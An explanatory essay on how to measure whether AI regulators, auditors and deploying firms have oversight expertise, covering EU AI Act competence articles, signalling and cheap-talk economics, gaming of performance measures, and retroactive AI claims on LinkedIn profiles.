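# Measuring whether regulators, auditors and firms have the expertise to oversee AI

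## What AI oversight expertise is and who is expected to have it

AI oversight expertise is the ability to find faults in an AI system or in how people use it, to judge how much those faults matter, and to leave sound systems alone. Under laws and company rules, officials who supervise the market, auditors who examine AI systems or the organisations behind them, and staff at firms that use AI are now expected to have it. It is hard to establish whether these people have it, because the ability shows only when someone encounters a faulty system and either notices the fault or doesn't. Psychologists, economists and medical educators have worked on the same problem in other occupations for decades, and most of what is known about measuring this kind of skill comes from them.

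### One review, step by step

An official at a national authority might have to review a bias audit of an employer's CV-ranking tool. The employer may have published a summary of the audit, as New York City has required since 2023. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, the category with the heaviest duties.

Suppose that, according to the summary, the tool put forward 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.80. American employment practice treats anything below 0.80 as a warning sign, so the tool just clears the line. An official who stops here has checked a division. A proper review takes rather more:

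- Finding out where the 2,000 applicants came from. The auditor may have pooled data from several employers, or worked with invented test CVs, and neither need resemble the people who apply to this firm.
- Asking who is missing. If another 1,500 applicants never stated their sex, the 0.80 describes only those who did.
- Looking hard at small groups. If the tool put forward 4 of 20 applicants from one ethnic group and 30% of the largest group, the ratio is 0.67. Two more successes would have made it 1.00. The official needs enough statistics to see that this figure can't carry a conclusion in either direction.
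- Learning how recruiters use the ranking. An audit of the top 30% is of little help if they only ever open the first ten CVs.
- Knowing discrimination law well enough to tell an ugly number from an unlawful practice.
- Deciding: ask for the data, open a case, or close the file.

The definition of oversight expertise also includes closing the file when a system is sound. An official who objects to every audit will catch all the bad ones, but the objections won't help anyone tell bad audits from good ones.

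How much a fault matters depends more on the setting than on the software. In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an object detector that is right 99% of the time. That accuracy may be enough for a security camera that sends alerts, but it would be unacceptable in a driverless car that has to detect pedestrians. They also point out that a system can meet an established technical measure of bias and still conflict with case law that the measure does not account for.

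Overseeing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) means following their conduct over time as well as checking individual answers, because some faults don't show up in any single output. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person. A reviewer who read its messages one at a time might have approved many of them, because the problem lay in the series of decisions.

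### What it is not

Oversight expertise overlaps with skill at building AI, but an engineer who can train a ranking model has had no particular reason to learn discrimination law or ask about the 1,500 missing applicants. Landa-Oregi and colleagues, who assess AI systems for industrial partners, describe developers who are experts in their own product but struggle to choose a suitable test for it or interpret the result.

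Skill at using AI is different again. A recruiter who uses an AI tool every day will be quick with it but may have stopped questioning it. Another kind of knowledge is the facts about AI that a short course teaches, such as what a false positive is and which uses the law bans. The EU's legal definition of "AI literacy" is closest to this. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the definition as the skills and knowledge for an informed deployment of AI, together with awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A person could meet this definition without ever having found a fault in an AI system.

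These abilities are probably somewhat correlated. Someone who has built models, for example, is likely to be better at guessing where they break. But an employer who treats one ability as a stand-in for another is assuming the correlation is strong instead of measuring it.

### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory from interactional expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is what a person needs to do a field's work, such as running an experiment or training a model. Interactional expertise is enough to discuss that work competently with the specialists who do it, but not to do it. People acquire it by spending a long time in specialists' company, as Collins did over years among gravitational-wave physicists. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered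 the same written questions about the field, and nine specialists tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins.

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans rank reading about a field well below both working in it and learning it by talking with its specialists. Someone can read a field's published papers and still not know which of them its specialists take seriously.

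There is a good case that supervisors need interactional expertise. No authority can employ a builder of every type of system it will meet, and much of a supervisor's work is asking questions and noticing evasive answers. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila, von Knebel argues that regulators who fall behind the technology lose the ability to ask critical questions of the firms they regulate. Landa-Oregi and colleagues write that in regulatory sandboxes, the supervised settings in which firms develop AI systems with guidance from an authority, developers and regulators each have expertise but lack the other's vocabulary. They add that national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. Neither paper includes a test of regulators' expertise. Landa-Oregi and colleagues base their claim about national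 authorities on their own dealings with clients and officials, and von Knebel draws on earlier scholarship and on cases such as Boeing's self-certification.

The objection is that the test Collins passed measured only how well he could talk about the field. Faults are often in things nobody is discussing, and the regulated firm influences what gets discussed. Von Knebel describes firms that share only selected evidence, leaving the regulator to decide on industry data alone. A supervisor who learned a field's language from its developers may also have picked up their blind spots. So someone eventually has to examine the data and redo the calculations.

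I think reviewing is itself a kind of work, so a supervisor needs contributory expertise in reviewing and interactional expertise in engineering, law and the trade where the system runs. Few individuals will have all of this expertise, but a team can if at least one member can rerun an analysis and the others can follow what that member found. This also affects measurement, because an interview with a panel of specialists mostly tests whether candidates can discuss a field, and testing whether they can review requires having them carry out a review.

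### What the rules demand

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets competence requirements for regulators, auditors and deploying firms. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. The amendments left the main competence articles almost unchanged, but postponed some of them and weakened the general duty on AI literacy.

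Article 70 of the AI Act sets the requirements for regulators. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which polices systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves outside assessors. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, states must give these authorities enough permanently available staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI technology and the data behind it. The staff must also have expertise in cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. The wording doesn't specify whether each official needs all of this expertise or the staff can have it collectively, though only the latter looks feasible.

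States must reassess these competence needs every year. Every two years, starting from 2 August 2025, they must also report to the Commission on the authorities' funding and staff and assess whether these are adequate. The next report is due by 2 August 2027. This is self-report, since states are assessing their own authorities, and the article does not require anyone to test officials. The 2026 amendments changed only the article's paragraph on guidance to businesses.

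Many member states have not clearly designated their authorities under the Act, and the expertise of an authority's staff cannot be measured until the authority has been named. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline for states to publish their authorities' contact details, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the Act, listed designations as clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria had set up a service desk for the Act but had not yet appointed either kind of authority.

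At EU level, the amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain systems, including most of those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Under a new paragraph in Article 64, the Office is to have "adequate resources". The more demanding wording, about permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise, appears only in a recital, which explains an EU law but is not binding. The public usually sees only the number of staff.

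The Act calls auditors "notified bodies", independent organisations that a state has approved to check products before sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, they need the necessary competence in their specific field and permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI. If they contract work out, they must keep enough competence in-house to evaluate the contractors' work. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 31*), and the amendments did not change them.

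The amendments added a list of codes that specify which systems a notified body is approved to assess. One code covers AI that processes images and video, another covers generative AI, and a third covers "emerging" technologies, including agents. The stated purpose is to ensure that notified bodies are fully competent for the systems they assess. A code can't ensure this by itself, because it only records the competence that a body claims and the notifying authority has accepted. The categories are also broad. For example, a single code covers all machine learning on text outside generative AI, whether the system filters spam or sorts CVs.

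Product-safety assessors that a state has already approved under other rules, such as those for medical devices, may use that approval to assess high-risk AI in those products, provided the approval process examined their competence against the relevant paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act. But they must apply for approval under the Act itself by 28 January 2028. Article 37 requires the Commission to investigate where there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence.

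The hiring tool, a CV sorter, would not normally go to a notified body. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the notified bodies' codes currently cover only biometric systems. The provider's own staff, the market surveillance authority and the employer therefore need to spot the fault.

Private certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It applies to organisations that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for handling AI, against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the company's way of working, not any particular model. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which require a certifier to set competence criteria for the people who carry out audits and those who decide on certificates, and to evaluate them. An annex suggests reviewing records,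 collecting feedback, interviewing, observing auditors at work and setting examinations. A certifier can claim to have evaluated competence whether it files CVs or watches its auditors on the job, though these methods differ greatly in what they can reveal.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the firm that deploys it. Under *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border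 work. Article 26, quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the deployer to ensure that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. Bank supervisors have an idea related to this authority requirement, "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed.

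None of this binds employers yet. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that bought its CV sorter in 2026 and keeps using it unchanged could therefore go for years without a duty under Article 26 to have a competent person oversee it.

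Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but in a weaker form than before. The old version required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of literacy. Since July 2026 they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, and the European Union has added that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Its stated reasons were that the old duty burdened smaller firms and that one strict duty did not suit every kind of company. Both reasons are reasonable, but a firm can now comply by offering training, whether or not anyone learns from it.

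### Some vocabulary for measuring it

"Necessary competence" and "in-depth understanding" cannot be observed directly and have to be inferred from what people do. Researchers call such a quality a *construct*. Oversight expertise is a construct, and a score on an AI quiz is at best a clue to it.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended skill. A test on the article numbers of the AI Act may rank people precisely by how well they remember those numbers, but a high score is not evidence that someone can inspect a hiring tool. One way to gather such evidence is to check whether high scorers also find more faults when they review audits whose faults the testers already know.

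The result of such a check is often a *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. Correlations are easy to overrate. If a test correlates at 0.3 with job performance, and both follow a bell curve, a candidate in the top half on the test has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 50% by chance.

*Reliability* is how far a score would stay the same on other tasks, on other days or with other markers. If one marker gives a review memo 8 out of 10 and another gives it 3, the score depends on the marker at least as much as on the writer. Poor reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.49 can't correlate above 0.70 with anything, however well its questions were chosen.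 Low validity doesn't limit reliability, so the quiz on article numbers could be almost perfectly reliable.

The *base rate* is the share of all the cases under review that have the fault. Without an estimate of it, counts of problems found, or of decisions that turned out right, mean very little. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 audits, of which 50 (5%) have a serious flaw. The official flags 80% of the flawed audits (the hit rate) and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). That makes 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so only about 30% of the flags are right. If half the audits were flawed, about 89% of the same official's flags would be right, with no change in skill. A colleague who approved all of the original 1,000 audits without reading them would be correct 95% of the time.

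### Knowing, doing and achieving

An assessor can look for expertise at three levels: what a person knows, what a person does, and what the institution achieves. In the hiring audit example, an official might be able to explain in an exam why a ratio based on 20 applicants is unstable. The same official might still miss the small sample in a real audit if nobody hinted at a problem. Even if the official notices it, the authority might fail to get the employer to act. The medical educator George Miller described similar levels for doctors in 1990, which he called "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". His levels cover only the individual, so they leave out a good deal when an official's finding has to pass through a head of unit, a legal department and possibly a court.

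The public wants good results from institutions, but these arrive slowly and in small numbers, and they depend on budgets and judges as much as on anyone's skill. Knowledge is cheap to test and easy to mark, but it is the furthest from those results. How people handle a realistic case falls between the two, both in how easy it is to measure and in how close it is to what the public wants.

The legal texts shift between these levels without distinguishing them. Article 70 requires understanding and knowledge so that authorities can fulfil their tasks effectively, then has states report on money and staff. These resources support all three levels, but having them isn't evidence that an authority has reached any level. Article 14 comes closest to describing conduct, since it covers detecting anomalies and overriding outputs, but it governs how providers design systems and doesn't require overseers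 to demonstrate any of this conduct.

Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at another. An official can find and report a flaw without anyone acting on it. An understaffed authority can also do better than its own staff could alone by using outside help, and the amended Act lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors. Its permanent staff would still need oversight expertise to recognise a bad expert report, although they would be reviewing a document instead of a system.

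## What signalling theory says about claims of skill

Staff usually know more about their own skill than their employer does, and an institution usually knows more about its staff than the public does. Signalling theory is the branch of economics that studies when outsiders can infer such private information from what its holder says or does. Economists first developed it for job applicants, but it applies to anyone trying to convince others of a claim, including a government that must persuade the European Commission that its AI officials are competent.

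### A credential that costs the less able more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket. The employer can't see how productive an applicant is, and may not find out until some time after hiring them, so it has to base the wage offer on what it can see. Spence used the word "signal" only for visible attributes that applicants can change, such as education, which takes money, time and effort to acquire, and not for fixed ones such as age.

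In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able workers are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a less able worker *y* but an able worker only *y*/2, because able workers find studying easier. For simplicity, he assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody will stop partway to *y\** or go beyond it, since neither brings any extra pay. Each worker therefore chooses between no education and exactly *y\**:

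- A less able worker gets 1 without the education and 2 − *y\** with it, so stays out if *y\** is above 1.
- An able worker gets 1 without it and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so acquires it if *y\** is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If the credential is a certificate in AI auditing with a threshold of 1.5, a less able worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1, while an able worker would spend 0.75 for the same gain, so only able workers enrol. The employer then finds that certificate holders are worth 2 and has no reason to change the offer.

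A threshold of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1 and only costs the able more, so a certificate that takes longer to earn isn't necessarily better evidence of skill. If half the workers are able, everyone would be better off with no certificate, because the employer would then pay everyone 1.5. With the certificate, the less able get 1 and the able keep less than 1.5 after paying for it.

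The separation depends entirely on the difference in cost. Suppose the course consists of written assignments that an AI model can do, and the cost falls to 0.3 for everybody. (*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) discusses a similar fall in the cost of job applications.) Both groups then enrol. If half of them are able, certificate holders are worth 1.5 on average, and the employer cuts their wage to 1.5. But as long as the employer assumes that anyone without a certificate is worth only 1, a certificate raises the wage by 0.5 and costs 0.3, so everyone keeps enrolling. The employer therefore never meets an applicant without a certificate, who could prove the assumption wrong. Spence concluded that a job requirement can be stable and still convey no information.

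Spence notes that a credential can be easier to earn for people who are good at one kind of work but no easier for people who are good at another. A degree in machine learning is presumably easier for good engineers, but it may not be easier for good reviewers. In Spence's model, the employer also eventually learns how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken beliefs. An authority may never learn which flawed audits its officials passed, so it could go on trusting a worthless credential for years.

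### Claims that cost nothing

Adding "AI auditing" to a CV or a LinkedIn profile takes the same few seconds whether or not the claim is true. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that they can still have value, depending on what the listener will do in response.

A firm might have two jobs to fill, one demanding and one easy. If able people would be bored in the easy job and less able people would be miserable in the demanding one, the firm can just ask applicants how able they are, because anyone who lies ends up in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor performance, everyone will claim to be able, and the firm learns nothing by asking.

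If a head of unit asks officials whether they would rather take a biometrics case or a hiring case, the answers will probably be useful, provided that nothing else depends on them. Answers are much less likely to be useful if the same officials are asked during a promotion round how good they are at biometrics.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a sender wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

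Suppose officials' skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each official would like the authority to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Exact self-ratings fail because everyone adds 10 if the authority takes the ratings at face value, and 20 if it subtracts 10. Two broad categories can work. Officials below 30 say "basic", the rest say "advanced", and the authority assumes the average of each band, 15 or 65. An official at 20 would like the authority to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so they say "basic". An official at exactly 30 would like it to believe 40, which is equally far from both, so they have no reason to prefer either answer.

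With this much exaggeration, officials' answers can't reliably sort them into more than two bands. If officials wanted the authority to overrate them by 25 points or more, their answers couldn't reliably sort them even into two. A ten-point scale on a skills questionnaire may therefore look more precise than the answers can be.

Cheap talk has also worked in practice. Horton, Johari and Kircher (2021), in *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, ran an experiment in a large online labour market, where employers could state how willing they were to pay for more experienced workers. The researchers collected these statements from all the employers but showed job-seekers only some of them. Job-seekers who could see the statements directed their applications to suitable employers and adjusted the wages they asked for, and the quality of matches improved. However, these employers had a reason to be accurate,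 because a false description of what they wanted would have brought them the wrong applicants. Someone who claims a skill in order to get paid for it has no such reason.

Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so a claim of expertise likely carries some information even when the person making it could gain by lying.

### What a claim and a test are worth

The information in a claim of expertise depends on how much more often experts make it than non-experts do. Suppose an authority has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 are experts in AI oversight, and 90% of the experts and 30% of the others say they have the expertise. That makes 90 true claims and 270 false ones. If the authority reports that it has 360 experts, it overstates the number by a factor of 3.6, even though 70% of the non-experts answered honestly.

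Now suppose the authority gives the claimants a test that 80% of experts and 10% of non-experts pass.

| Group | Experts | Others | Share who are experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Claim expertise | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Claim it and pass the test | 72 | 27 | 73% |

Experts are three times as likely as others to claim the skill, so their share rises from 10% of all staff to 25% of those who claim it. They are also eight times as likely to pass the test, which raises their share to 73% of the claimants who pass. The claim still helps, because if all 1,000 staff took the test, 170 would pass and only 47% of them would be experts. But requiring both the claim and the test excludes 28 experts: 10 who never claimed the skill and 18 who failed the test.

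These percentages are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the authority starts paying a bonus to self-declared experts and 60% of the others now claim the skill, the pool grows to 630 people, only 14% of whom are experts. Asking people the same question twice won't help, because those who overclaimed the first time will overclaim again.

The calculation also assumes that non-experts who overclaim are no better at passing tests than those who don't. That may well be wrong, since people who are good at presenting themselves may also be good at taking tests. If 20% of the overclaimers passed instead of 10%, the share of experts among those who passed would fall from 73% to 57%.

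### When people can game the measure

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their "natural action", meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and in their "gaming ability", meaning how easily they can raise their score. An observer who sees a high score can't tell whether it reflects skill or gaming. As the stakes rise, observers learn more from scores about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

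A simple version of the model fits on one line:

score = skill + stakes × gaming ability

Suppose skill and gaming ability vary equally among staff and are unrelated to each other. When the stakes are 0, all the variation in scores reflects skill. At stakes of 1, half of it does. At stakes of 2, only a fifth does, because the variation from gaming grows with the square of the stakes and is now four times the variation from skill. The correlation between score and skill falls from 1 to 0.71 to 0.45.

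People can make themselves look more skilled without cheating, by learning the format of a quiz or collecting the easiest badges. Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. For example, an authority might use an internal quiz to decide who needs training, and get fairly reliable results. If it then prints the average score in its annual report, managers have a reason to coach their staff for the quiz, and the scores become less useful for deciding who needs training.

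This is a form of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. It is usually paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the measure gets worse only because people differ in how well they can game it. If everyone could add the same 10 points to their score, the ranking would stay the same and an observer could subtract the 10.

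Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), recommends giving a score less weight than the data seem to justify. In one example, a decision-maker who doesn't account for gaming gives the score a weight of 1. One who keeps re-estimating as people adapt settles at about 0.68, but a weight of about 0.59 gives the most accurate decisions. The lower weight reduces the reward for gaming, so people do less of it and their scores become more informative.

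In this example, the mean squared error is 1 whether a manager ignores the scores and treats everyone as average or trusts the scores fully. The error falls to about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and about 0.29 at 0.59. Most of the benefit comes from allowing for gaming at all, although Frankel and Kartik show that the last step, from 0.68 to 0.59, can matter far more under other assumptions. The lower weight is also hard to keep to, because once people game the scores less, the data would support a weight of about 0.74, and a manager will be tempted to use it.

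In a large natural experiment in Brazil, exam scores predicted college results better when the stakes were higher, whereas the muddled-information view might lead us to expect the opposite. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a national school-leaving exam that was originally used to measure the quality of high schools. From 2009, federal universities began to adopt it for admissions, in different years in different states, so similar students sat the same exam with either little or a great deal at stake. With higher stakes, the scores' correlations with staying in college and graduating rose by roughly 10–30%. The correlations also rose among students on the same college programmes.

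The score gap between private and public schools widened by about 10%, with especially large gains at private schools that built their curriculum around test preparation. So students, or their schools, were responding to the stakes. But the gains covered a wide range of skills, and tended to be larger in the skills that best predicted college results. Preparing for the exam seems either to have taught students something useful or to have shown a capacity for work that also helps at university.

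Frankel and Kartik had allowed for this, since an observer may care about gaming ability too. The disagreement is therefore about what people do when they prepare. The Brazilian exam took two days and had 180 questions in four subjects, plus an essay. It is hard to do well on an exam like that without learning the material. A 20-question quiz on the AI Act is much easier to cram for, and a count of staff with "AI" in their job titles can go up without anyone learning anything. If a test consists of finding faults in realistic audits, practising for it might be a good use of an official's time.

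### Institutions as senders

Institutions have reasons to look competent. A regulator needs firms, courts and the public to accept its decisions. An audit firm wants clients, and a company that deploys AI wants approval for its systems. Each also chooses much of the evidence that outsiders see.

In Spence's theory, evidence of skill helps distinguish competent institutions from incompetent ones if it is harder or riskier for the incompetent ones to produce. Appointing a head of AI oversight or sending 50 people on a course is about equally easy for both. Inviting outsiders to repeat a sample of finished reviews is much riskier for an institution whose reviews are weak, because the results could embarrass it publicly.

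Organisations can also gain by understating their resources. When EU member states report on whether their authorities' resources are adequate, an authority that wants a bigger budget has a reason to say that they aren't. It can do this without admitting to any lack of skill, by saying that its experts are excellent but too few. A report of a staff shortage may sound like an admission, but that doesn't make it more reliable than a claim of competence.

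Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, gives examples of institutions gaming performance measures, such as hospitals that admit healthier patients and law schools that hire their own graduates. An AI authority that reported the share of its reviews completed on time could similarly raise that share by choosing simple cases. An audit firm could keep its rate of overturned findings low by making only findings that nobody would bother to dispute.

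The bodies that design the measures may have similar incentives. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI evaluation is subject to the same competitive pressures as AI development. They draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, checking regularly that each measure still tracks what it was meant to, and letting each benchmark expire unless someone revalidates it. They are writing mainly about tests of AI models, but the advice applies equally well to tests of the people who oversee them. Because exam questions leak, an expiry date would be particularly useful for a staff exam.

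Institutions can also mislead by leaving things out. Economists have separate models for senders who can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and in these models silence often reveals what the sender is withholding. For example, four audit firms might take the same outside test and score 80, 60, 40 and 20. If none of them publishes, clients assume each firm scored the average, 50, so the best firm gains by publishing its 80. Clients then assume an average of 40 for the other three, so the firm with 60 publishes as well, and after that the firm with 40. Clients can then infer that the last firm scored 20. But this only works if clients know that every firm has a score. At present, an audit firm that publishes no test results may never have taken a test.

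### Reputation, liability and repeated dealings

This account is arguably too pessimistic about institutions. Spence was writing about job-seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. He noted that a reputation for reliability can make prominent senders' claims credible, as signalling costs do for job-seekers. He used his own essay as an example, because an author who expects to publish again has a reason to describe the current paper accurately. Regulators and large audit firms expect to operate for decades, so they may have a similar reason to describe their expertise accurately.

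Even a firm with an enormous reputation to protect may cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests. How well reputation deters a firm depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose an audit firm could earn €100,000 in profit by taking on a biometric system that it doesn't know how to assess, and would lose €1 million in later business if it were found out. Overclaiming is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. If the chance is 2%, the loss would have to exceed €5 million to deter the firm. The chance may well be low in AI oversight, since an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool will rarely know that the tool was at fault, let alone that an auditor missed it.

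Some people learn a lot about a regulator's expertise by dealing with it repeatedly. A company's lawyers probably need only a few meetings to discover that an official can't follow a technical answer. But the company gains from a weak supervisor, so it has little reason to tell anyone. A regulator's reputation for competence may therefore be most accurate among the firms it regulates and least accurate among the public. The public also can't switch regulators, as an audit firm's dissatisfied clients could switch auditors.

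Liability works by making false claims expensive. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places costly lying on a continuum between cheap talk and evidence that nobody can fake. When lying is possible but costly, senders still inflate their claims, but the claims carry some information. A listener who takes them literally will be misled, but one who knows roughly how much senders exaggerate can partly correct for it.

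Penalties for false claims of skill work only if someone can prove the claims false. If an audit firm says that six of its staff have passed a named exam, a court can check. A claim that the staff have an "in-depth understanding" of AI is much harder to check, so a cautious firm will prefer that wording. Regulators could make liability more effective by requiring claims that outsiders can check, such as how many staff took a particular test, how many passed, and who marked it.

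## What profile data and staff counts show

People's existing descriptions of themselves are the easiest evidence of expertise to collect. Researchers search millions of LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many workers have AI skills, and institutions publish the number of AI specialists they employ. Both figures are based on self-reports, no matter how many are combined. Their usefulness depends on the question they are used to answer.

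### Editing jobs that have already ended

People can rewrite any part of their LinkedIn profiles at any time. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they change entries about the past parts of their careers. Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, had been logging changes to US profiles since August 2020. The researchers took its full copies of the profiles from September 2022 and January 2026 and undid the logged changes one at a time to recover roughly what each profile contained in any given month. They kept only profiles that existed in September 2022 and had at least 100 connections by the end of the period, to limit the influence of fake and inactive accounts. That left 29.4 million profiles.

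The researchers looked only at edits that people made to a job's title or description at least 60 days after leaving it, because an edit to a current job may just reflect new duties. The edit dates are approximate because Revelio revisits each profile only every few weeks. The researchers assumed that each edit happened halfway between two visits, and dropped the 9.7% of updates where the visits were more than four months apart.

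About one user in five had made at least one such edit (19.7% in the text of the paper, 19.2% in its abstract). These were mostly not late corrections, since the median edit came more than four years after the person had left the job. The rates vary enormously between groups:

| Group | Profiles | Made at least one retroactive edit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 29,448,462 | 19.7% |
| Under 30 | 3,008,166 | 38.1% |
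| 60 and over | 2,163,018 | 9.8% |
| MBA holders | 1,822,779 | 29.3% |
| AI product managers | 1,321 | 70.6% |
| AI leadership roles | 3,315 | 56.6% |
| Dental surgeons | 2,538 | 2.4% |

AI product managers have the highest rate of profile edits among more than 5,000 occupations, at 70.6%. This is a little alarming because an authority looking for AI specialists would recruit from groups like this one. But the figure covers edits of every kind, including a product manager tidying up the description of a 2017 marketing job, whether or not the new text mentions AI.

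Job searches also offer an innocent explanation for part of the gap, because people are more likely to edit old jobs on their profiles when they are looking for new ones. Among workers who changed employer, the share making a retroactive edit rose from 1.1% one year before the move to a peak of 2.4%. AI product management is a young occupation, so many people in it have probably changed jobs recently.

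Bloom and colleagues counted how often retroactive profile edits added "AI", "artificial intelligence", "GPT" or "LLM" to an old job, and subtracted the edits that removed these words. The net rate was fairly flat until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then rose more than sixfold, though it has fallen somewhat in recent months. People had also been adding words about diversity and inclusion to old jobs for years, but began deleting them around the time of the US government's orders against diversity programmes in early 2025. The jobs themselves had not changed, and the researchers read such edits as evidence of what workers believe employers want to hear, which seems right.

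The edits may be accurate. An analyst who built a fraud-detection model in 2018 might have called it "predictive analytics" then and "AI" now, and both descriptions would be fair. Bloom and colleagues observed that the text changed, but they didn't check any edit against what the person had done in the job or measure anyone's skill.

Many people also had help from language models with the wording. Before ChatGPT, about 0.3% of retroactive profile edits contained words that these models overuse, such as "delve" and "showcase". By August 2023, about 3% did. People with doctorates used these words less than people with bachelor's degrees, and graduates of the seven most prestigious American business schools used them about half as often as MBA holders in general. A well-written profile was never strong evidence of skill, and it now takes less effort to produce.

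### What hindsight does to the numbers

Estimates of how common AI work was in 2022 can depend on when the profiles were collected. Bloom and colleagues used the 2026 profiles to count how many of the jobs people held in 2022 mentioned AI, then repeated the count with the profiles as they stood in 2022. The 2026 version gave a figure about 30% higher.

So if 100 of every 10,000 jobs mentioned AI in 2022, about 130 of the same 10,000 mention it in 2026 profiles. Roughly 30 in 130, or 23%, of the "AI jobs of 2022" got that label afterwards. The error also makes AI work appear to have started earlier and spread more slowly than it did. If 300 of every 10,000 jobs mention AI in 2026, the number has tripled since 2022, but a researcher using 2026 profiles would find that it grew only 2.3 times.

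Some of the 30% may come from honest updates. If someone started a job in 2021, still held it in 2024 and added AI to the description when the work changed, that would also raise the 2022 count, because a single description covers the whole job. The 60-day rule applies to the figures on retroactive edits but not to the comparison of the two snapshots, which includes every change. On the other hand, Revelio's log starts in 2020 and misses earlier rewrites.

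Using dated versions of profiles removes hindsight, because each year's figure comes from what people wrote that year. Employers can do the same with CVs. An authority that wants to know how many of its staff had worked on AI before 2023 would do better to check the CVs they submitted when they applied, and the job descriptions their managers wrote at the time, than to survey them in 2026. A dated CV can still contain exaggerations.

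Researchers who keep only well-connected profiles to improve their data may make this problem worse, because users with more than 500 connections were nearly three times as likely to have edited an old job as users with 100 to 200.

### Counting AI skills across a country

Governments often compare their workforces using "AI skill penetration". Stanford University's annual AI Index and OECD.AI, the OECD's policy website on AI, both publish versions of it, with data from LinkedIn. The calculation runs as follows:

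1. For each occupation in a country, LinkedIn counts how often members list each skill on their profiles.
2. It weights the counts so that skills typical of the occupation move up and skills that everybody lists move down, and keeps the top 50.
3. It works out what share of those 50 are AI skills. If 4 of the top 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, penetration among engineers is 8%.
4. To compare countries, it averages across occupations and divides the result by the same average for a benchmark, such as all the countries in the sample.

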